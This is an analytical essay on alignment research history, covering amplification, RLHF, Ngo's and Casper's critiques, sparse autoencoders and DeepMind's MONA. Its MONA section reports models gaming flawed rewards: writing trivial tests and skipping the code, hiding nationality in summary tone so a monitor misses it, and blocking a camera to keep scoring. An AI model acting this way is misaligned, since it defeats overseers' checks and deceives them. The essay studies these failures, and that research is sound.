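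Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested amplification on algorithmic puzzles and found that models could learn complex behaviour efficiently this way. A model might, for example, have to work out where a card ends up after 64 identical shuffles, which it can do by solving the problem for 32 shuffles twice. The paper also compares amplification with Expert Iteration, which resembles the training of DeepMind's Go programs. A Go program searches for better moves than it would have chosen at a glance, then learns to choose them without searching. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference is that amplification uses no external reward. In Go the rules determine who won, whereas amplification is for questions where nothing outside the process can be used to check the answer.

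The safety claim is that good intentions carry through the rounds. If each session is the work of a well-meaning person, or of a model that faithfully imitates one, the whole should be as trustworthy as its parts. Yudkowsky objected that this moves the hard part of the problem into the interactions between the copies, where it is easy to miss. Well-meaning copies can still jointly reach a decision that none of them would defend. Imitation may also be imperfect. If each round had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the person's intentions, ten rounds would have only about a 60 per cent chance. Hubinger's version is meant to prevent this by having the person and model together inspect the new model whenever it changes.

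Nobody has refuted iterated amplification or carried out the full plan with a capable model. Perhaps the closest attempt was at OpenAI, where researchers trained a model to summarise short passages of a book and then to summarise the summaries, with middling results. Amplification has therefore failed only in the loose sense that developers didn't adopt it, and a working component could in principle still raise the chance that the full plan would work.

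### Where RLHF came in

The component people usually mean is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of a model's outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second rates highly. OpenAI used this method to make its language models follow instructions, and RLHF became a standard step in building chatbots.

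In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he thought in 2015, and still thinks, that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to train a system to act in ways that people judge to be good. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and because a system could behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He hoped amplification would help with the first problem by giving the judges AI assistance.

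But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper problems. Amplification and debate also need such judgements. He therefore worked on RLHF to show that the first step was possible and to get people working on the next ones.

Christiano's claim for RLHF was thus fairly modest, and other people doubted it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said he hadn't expected the method to work for his company's chatbot because "just using RL seemed too easy". It did work, so Christiano was right about something that well-informed people got wrong.

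RLHF's success should have raised people's estimates of amplification by different amounts, depending on why they doubted it. Suppose amplification needs human feedback to be affordable and the combined copies to be safe, with independent chances of 50 and 20 per cent. The plan then has a 10 per cent chance of working. RLHF's success shows that human feedback is affordable, which raises the plan's chance to 20 per cent, but the chance that the combination is safe is still 20 per cent. Yudkowsky's objection was about whether the combination would be safe. RLHF trains one model on people's ratings, without building an overseer out of copies, so it would have worked just as well if he was right.

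### Ngo's history of pragmatic alignment

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, describes three similar proposals that were circulating around 2018: amplification, debate, and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Whatever their merits as theory, he writes, they were "immediately decoupled from the engineering work" that their proposers actually did. That work was RLHF, first on simple behaviours in toy environments and then on language models. Ngo thinks it differed very little from what a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done.

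He points out that Christiano's theoretical case for amplification relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, but the language-model papers went beyond imitation and added RLHF because it performed better. So for the version of amplification that learns only by imitation, the part that survived wasn't the one the safety argument depended on. Other versions train on ratings, so RLHF fits them better.

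Ngo's larger subject is what he calls "pragmatic alignment". He uses the term for a community that justified its research by its expected consequences and almost never challenged people who misused such arguments. He traces it through three companies, two of which he worked for:

- At OpenAI, Dario Amodei justified building larger language models partly by saying that alignment research needed them. Researchers also presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as alignment work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A former team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
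- At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's proposers, started the company's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.
- At Anthropic, the first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Later work replaced some of the human feedback with feedback from AI.

The researchers had justified RLHF as a step towards scalable oversight. To a first approximation, Ngo writes, "this next thing never came".

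If Ngo is right that someone with no interest in amplification would have done the same engineering, the success of that engineering belongs in the top row of the table. But "immediately" seems too strong, because the record fits a plan that stalled at least as well as one that nobody meant to follow. Christiano planned to build a first version of amplification with language models around the end of 2018, though he admits that his timetable was about 2.5 times too optimistic. His team later began experiments in which people needed AI help with parts of a task, and he left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory. He and Ngo largely agree that little came of the later steps. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says that neither got far. Christiano wrote in the comments on his own essay that most follow-up work to RLHF "didn't work that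 well for GPT-3".

### Replies to Ngo

In a comment on Ngo's essay, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended Christiano for working on RLHF before debate. Marks argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and got good results, they wouldn't have known whether the debate itself was helping or the improvement came simply from training on human judgements. They needed RLHF as a baseline to tell the difference. This is a good reason to have developed RLHF first, but it also means that RLHF's success can't count in favour of debate or amplification, which would have to outperform it.

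Ngo replied that Marks was thinking too much about whether methods work and too little about what researchers could learn from them. In another reply, he sorted research into three types. The first directly addresses the hard parts of alignment, the second aims to make more of the first possible, and the third aims to make more of the second possible. In Ngo's account, which he admits is very stylised, Christiano began with the first type and moved to the second with RLHF, while Amodei offered the third by building larger models. Ngo thinks people came to count all three types as alignment research, although the arguments linking one type to the next were weak.

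A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky, a critic of this style of research, had liked OpenAI's RLHF work. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had actually praised a follow-up paper on summarising text, because the researchers realised that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard and then measured how far they could push it. Ngo said that this moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

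That concession is about whether the research was worth doing, and so is much of the argument over RLHF's side effects. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF accounted for nearly all of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT's release sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano thought that ChatGPT's success owed more to its convenient interface, and that training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure after Habryka explained that it was relative to total AI investment of $200–500 billion. Christiano estimated that an increase of this size might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two.

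OpenAI had found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo used this result against Christiano, but accepted that the true advantage could be much smaller after Beth Barnes suggested that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently hadn't been trained with RLHF, produced alarming conversations in early 2023. Habryka took this as a sign that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, though nobody in the discussion knew exactly how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

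Christiano defends himself against the charge of speeding up AI by saying that other people would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, sooner or later. This makes him less responsible for its harms, but it also makes it harder to treat RLHF's success as a vindication of amplification, the theory behind it. If engineers with no interest in amplification would have found RLHF useful for their own reasons, its usefulness is weak evidence for the theory.

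To his credit, Christiano doesn't claim that the original proposal was right. He warns against a "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment, and says each piece of research needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. Ngo thinks others were less careful. Christiano had predicted that AI would advance more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and that developers might build very capable systems without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. Ngo believes both predictions have proved right, but says people also treated them as support for OpenAI's research and its whole strategy, which the predictions weren't about.

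### Do reasoning models confirm amplification?

Some people think reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are better confirmation. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024. If we think of a language model as a rough imitation of a person, letting it reason at length is like giving that person more time and more helpers, and training a model on the conclusions is like the imitation step in Christiano's plan.

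The resemblance holds for capability. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, each doubling of the computing power o1 used to answer raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition by about the same number of points. Developers can also pass the benefit on to a model that costs less to run. Hoogland notes in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese reasoning model R1, after learning from the full-sized model, beat two leading models of the time on several hard mathematics benchmarks. These results support the idea that a system can improve by working slowly and then learning to give the same answers more quickly.

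Go programs had already shown this, however, and Christiano and colleagues said in 2018 that their own method differed in being meant to work without an external reward. Reasoning models seem to have been trained with one. *o1 a technical primer* points out that o1 improved greatly in subjects with right answers, or something close to them, and hardly at all in subjective ones such as creative writing. Hoogland reads R1 as evidence that "guess & check" is enough, meaning that the model tries many solutions and training reinforces the correct ones. In the 2018 paper's terms, this is much closer to Expert Iteration than to amplification.

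Stanford's objection is weaker here than against defenders of old physics. Six years before o1, amplification's proposers said which part of it mattered, so nobody has to decide this by looking back from today's models. The part that has succeeded is the one amplification shares with an older method.

Reasoning models also lack the person who, in amplification, decides how to divide each question and combines the answers. Amplification's safety claim depends on that person's role. In training of the kind Hoogland describes, a program checks the final answer and nobody needs to approve the steps, so a chain of thought can reach a correct answer through steps that no person would endorse. We should expect reasoning models to work almost as well as they do even if amplification's safety claim is false, so their success should raise a 10 per cent estimate of the probability that the claim is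 true to about 10.5 per cent.

Training on AI feedback matches another part of the plan. At Anthropic, a model has judged outputs against written principles, and developers have trained its successor on those judgements. This is closer to what Christiano had in mind, because one model helps to supervise the next on questions that no program can grade. But here too people are largely no longer involved, and Ngo doubts that Anthropic can still reliably track whether its models are deceiving it.

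A direct test of the safety claim would need questions whose answers the experimenters know but keep out of training. People with little time would answer them with help from a weak model, and the experimenters would train the model on those answers for several rounds. They could also give the first model a small hidden bias, such as a habit of favouring one company's products. If the bias shrank each round, or if people using the old model caught it when they inspected the new one, that would be evidence for the part of amplification that its critics doubt. If the bias grew while the answers to ordinary questions kept improving, the method would be making models more capable without keeping them trustworthy.

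## When does a new name take credit for an old idea?

Even when a component clearly works, people may credit the wrong idea or the wrong researchers for it. A group can rename part of an older proposal and present it as new. It can also reuse a respected name for work that has little to do with the original proposal.

Psychologists call it the jangle fallacy when people treat one thing as two because it has two names, and the jingle fallacy when they treat two things as one because they share a name. Both errors are easy to make in psychology. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, cite a count of more than 38,000 traits, abilities and other constructs in one database of psychological tests, most of which researchers seldom use.

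Grit, a popular name for sticking to long-term goals, is a likely case of the jangle fallacy. Psychologists already measured conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, productive and responsible. *New wine in an old bottle?* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020) cites an analysis of many earlier studies that found a correlation of 0.84 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the paper's own study of 1,244 people, perseverance, one of the two parts of grit, was almost indistinguishable from productiveness. The other part, keeping the same interests over time, seemed to be something new.

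*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* (Lee, Godwin and colleagues, 2024) compares two common tests that are both meant to measure reading comprehension. In the team's earlier studies, scores on the two tests had correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15. One test turned out to be unreliable, and random error lowers a correlation, so the tests may have more in common than these figures suggest. But in an experiment with 91 people, only the other test predicted how their reading sped up with practice.

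The jangle fallacy can mislead a research funder about risk. Suppose a funder supports two agendas that each have a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²) if they are independent, but only about 20 per cent if they are the same idea under two names. Anyone who searches only for the new name will also miss the old idea's failures.

Using the word "debate" for two different methods can lead to the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that things are the same because they share a name. The theorems about debate concern long arguments that two AI systems break into pieces, while in most experiments called debate, the debaters argue in front of a judge who reads the whole exchange. A reader who misses this difference might think that the theorems' guarantees apply to the experimental method, or that the experiments confirm the theorems.

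### Good reasons to rename

Sometimes an old name implies a claim that has been refuted. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley called a gas he had isolated "dephlogisticated air", because he believed that burning released phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier, who rejected phlogiston, renamed the gas oxygen. The new name was an improvement, but it didn't make Lavoisier the first to isolate the gas. It also reflected his own mistaken belief that all acids contain oxygen, since it means "acid-former".

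A new name also helps when the meaning has changed. One extension of doubly-efficient debate has no second debater, so calling it debate would be misleading. When two fields reach an idea separately, each will naturally have its own word for it, and nobody is at fault at first. But once researchers know about the other field, they should mention both words so that readers can find both literatures.

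### Casper's charge

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that people who study the insides of AI systems for safety reasons were reinventing and renaming other researchers' work. His post *EIS V* describes a small community held together by personal ties, where he often heard people advise newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time reading. He had helped write a survey of interpretability research, and only 4 of its 21 sections drew largely on that community.

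Casper's best example is superposition, the idea that led safety researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the related finding that one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Safety researchers call such neurons "polysemantic". Other machine-learning researchers had studied tangled representations as "entanglement" since at least 2012, and had published enough to fill a survey. Casper says influential papers by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017 and 2020 barely engaged with this work, though he thinks a later paper did much better. He concludes that two groups worked on the same problem under different names.

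Even the terminology wasn't new. According to Casper, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had written about "polysemous" words and "superposition" in a 2016 paper on how computers represent words with several meanings.

Casper makes a smaller complaint about "contrast consistent search", a method for detecting when a model outputs something it represents as false. He would call it contrastive probing, which would connect it to earlier work on probes. He also thinks calling the method unsupervised was wrong, because it needs pairs of true and false statements.

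Some of his other examples are weaker. He compares explaining a neural network to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a specification. Program synthesis is so hard that there are textbooks about its difficulties, and he thinks safety researchers should expect the same ones. A commenter agreed that safety researchers might learn from the field but thought "reinventing" and "renaming" were much too strong. That seems right, because different problems can be hard for the same reason.

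Casper also says that finding deception is almost the same technical problem as finding trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker usually plants by tampering with a model's training data. Another commenter replied that methods for finding trojans look for behaviour that changes sharply on a particular cue, whereas deception depends more on a system's reasoning and may not change its behaviour so obviously.

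The comments also discuss finite factored sets, a theory of causation that safety researchers had been studying. One person had apparently suggested that academic work already covered it. When asked where, the person explained that the academic theory was different but also addressed how to study causes when nobody has said in advance which variables matter. This is a much weaker criticism than saying the work had already been done, because a different answer to an old question can still be new, though researchers should read the earlier answers.

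One critic strongly objected to Casper's post, arguing that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable. Casper said he didn't know a good argument for this and asked for one. One possible argument is that when two groups reach the same result independently, their agreement is some evidence that it isn't a fluke. A new description of an old problem can also suggest new experiments. But researchers can get both benefits and still learn about the older work after finishing their own.

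### Dictionary learning before SAEs

Dictionary learning is a fair test of whether Casper's complaint applies more widely, because it isn't among his examples and most safety research on SAEs appeared after his post.

The basic idea, known as sparse coding or sparse dictionary learning, is much older than SAEs. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a computer rebuild small patches of photographs from as few learned patterns as possible. The patterns came to resemble short edges, much like those that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. Arora's 2016 paper used sparse coding to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. In 2021 Olshausen and others applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

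The name "sparse autoencoder" (SAE) was old too. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites papers from 2011 and 2013 for the name. It also distinguishes SAEs from sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of dictionary entries for each input. An SAE instead uses a trained encoder to calculate a combination in one pass.

The earlier dictionary, with directions for rain (1, 0), Paris (0, 1) and legal language (0.6, 0.8), shows how this shortcut reduces accuracy. Given the activation (3, 4), sparse coding can search the possible combinations and find 5 × legal language. A simple encoder might measure how strongly the activation points in each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. Using all three rebuilds the activation as (6, 8), twice its proper size, because the encoder has counted the same information twice. Training reduces this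 kind of error but can't always remove it. The "amortisation gap" in the paper's title is the accuracy lost by replacing the search with a single pass. That single pass makes an SAE fast enough to process billions of activations.

The newer work also used the dictionaries in a new way, to find a large language model's own concepts and test them by changing the model's activity. Anthropic's researchers chose SAEs because they had found that standard dictionary learning overfitted badly.

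Two groups that worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) acknowledged the connection to earlier work. In a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed SAEs as a way to deal with superposition, and they cited three older papers on sparse coding where they introduced the method. Anthropic's researchers described their SAE as a weak dictionary learning algorithm and said they were building on earlier work.

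*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of another team, lists what the two teams did similarly and differently. It says that both followed the interim report, though the paper's author didn't know how directly the report had influenced Anthropic. The author regards the two teams' work as a form of replication. If both were following the same report, their agreement shows that others can repeat the method, but it is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be.

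Casper's complaint therefore doesn't apply to dictionary learning, at least in these papers. The greater danger is the jingle fallacy. Someone who hears that SAEs do dictionary learning might assume that mathematicians' earlier proofs about when sparse coding works also cover SAEs. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that the older results don't directly address the methods now used on language models. It credits a 2025 paper, published well after SAEs had become popular, with a key step towards a theory of when an SAE can identify the right concepts.

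The older literature can still help with new designs. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind sparse coding and presents an SAE built on different assumptions about how concepts are arranged. This SAE finds some concepts that other SAEs miss.

Casper's later criticism of SAEs was about their usefulness. In May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and in *EIS XIII* (2024) he called its experiments brilliant but said the paper had fallen short of his expectations. He had begun to worry that the research did more for Anthropic's image than for practical safety. Eight months later he co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the community evidently did not shut him out.

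### MONA and approval-directed agents

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the rule that an agent should choose the action its human operator would rate most highly on reflection. *Approval directed agents* explains that if capable machines pursue their own objectives, those objectives could shape the future as much as ours do. Christiano expected his alternative to provide the benefits of goal-directed behaviour in most situations, while being easier to define and more robust to errors. He also thought the overseer wouldn't need to be intelligent enough to judge the whole future of the world.

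Eleven years later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a similar idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so it can teach a system to take a harmless-looking step now because the step will let it cheat later. MONA rewards an action only for

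immediate reward + overseer's approval

In MONA, approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without observing its consequences. The system then has no incentive to prepare to cheat later unless the preparation looks good to the overseer. If the immediate reward is zero and the approval is the operator's rating on reflection, MONA's rule is the same as Christiano's.

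In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but didn't check whether they were varied. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act like a bad programmer at first so that it would have something to learn.

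After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged. Because of a small penalty for long code, leaving out the sorting function earned it an extra 0.016 points. The MONA system sorted the list, and it scored lower on the training reward but better on separate tests it hadn't written.

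In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that income and expenses predicted the rewarded answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

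The MONA system scored about 0.4, and the ordinary system scored higher. The ordinary system had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. The penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both systems, so the monitor hadn't detected the change in tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary system's score dropped sharply, but the MONA system's did not.

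In the third experiment, a simple program on a four-by-four grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

| Christiano's claim | Evidence from MONA |
|---|---|
| Approval gives the benefits of pursuing goals | Mixed: the code was better, but MONA would probably miss good strategies that surprise the overseer |
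| It is more robust to errors | Supported in three small tests with flawed rewards |
| It is easier to define | Doubtful: one plausible way of calculating approval brought the cheating back |
| The overseer needn't be extremely intelligent | Hardly tested: no system was far more capable than its overseer |

The cheating came back in the loan task when the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The system in training learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. This supports the requirement that approval depend on whether a plan looks good beforehand, but it also shows that developers could easily define approval incorrectly.

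We learn more from the experiments about short-sighted training than about human approval. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the system for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results were much the same. Approval mattered more in the grid experiment, where the program needed it to solve the task without looking further ahead. But the researchers calculated that approval from a program that already solved the task perfectly. Nobody in these experiments judged plans on reflection, as Christiano's overseer would.

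Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's 2014 essay, say it has "a similar conceptual target", and describe their contribution as making the idea precise enough for experiments. They also cite Ngo's arguments against short-sighted training and several methods that resemble theirs. These acknowledgements are honest, but they come in the related work section. The abstract and introduction don't mention approval-directed agents, so someone who stops there could easily think the whole idea is new.

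The new name is still reasonable, because MONA combines approval with ordinary short-term rewards, specifies what information the approval may use, and comes with new experiments. The researchers also report a fourth experiment, in which two systems bid against each other at auctions. It was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the cheating they had expected. They admit that MONA can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. They also don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

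### What a reader can check

Citations are the easiest thing to check, but where they appear and how the paper describes the older work also matter. A paper that names its predecessor where it introduces the idea gives clearer credit than one that mentions it only in a list of related work. Reading the older work will show whether it contains the same claim or only the same question.

Replacing the new name with the old one also helps show which claims still sound new. If we call an SAE a fast form of sparse coding, its use on large language models is still new, but the idea of a sparse dictionary isn't. If we call MONA a form of approval-directed training, the experiments and the rules for calculating approval are still new.

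A new result is harder to judge, because people who knew the older idea might have expected it. The best check is to run both methods on the same tasks. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, similarly recommends checking whether two psychological tests relate to other variables in the same way. A second name probably adds little if two alignment methods succeed and fail on the same tasks to the same degree. But if one works where the other doesn't, it may deserve its own name, even if both started from the same idea.

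Work can be useful even if the wrong people get credit for it. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* accepts that grit is a case of the jangle fallacy, but reports that grit was still associated with career success after controlling for conscientiousness. Similarly, if Olah's early papers gave too little credit to research on entanglement, that was unfair to the earlier researchers and unhelpful to readers, but it didn't make the papers' experiments wrong.

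Honestly crediting earlier work doesn't make a component useful either. SAE researchers cited the work on sparse coding, but SAEs still performed worse than simpler methods in most practical tests. Farquhar and colleagues were right to cite Christiano, but the citation isn't evidence that a person's approval can safely guide a system much more capable than that person. To find out, researchers would need to test MONA with an overseer much weaker than the system, on tasks where the researchers know the right answers and the overseer doesn't.
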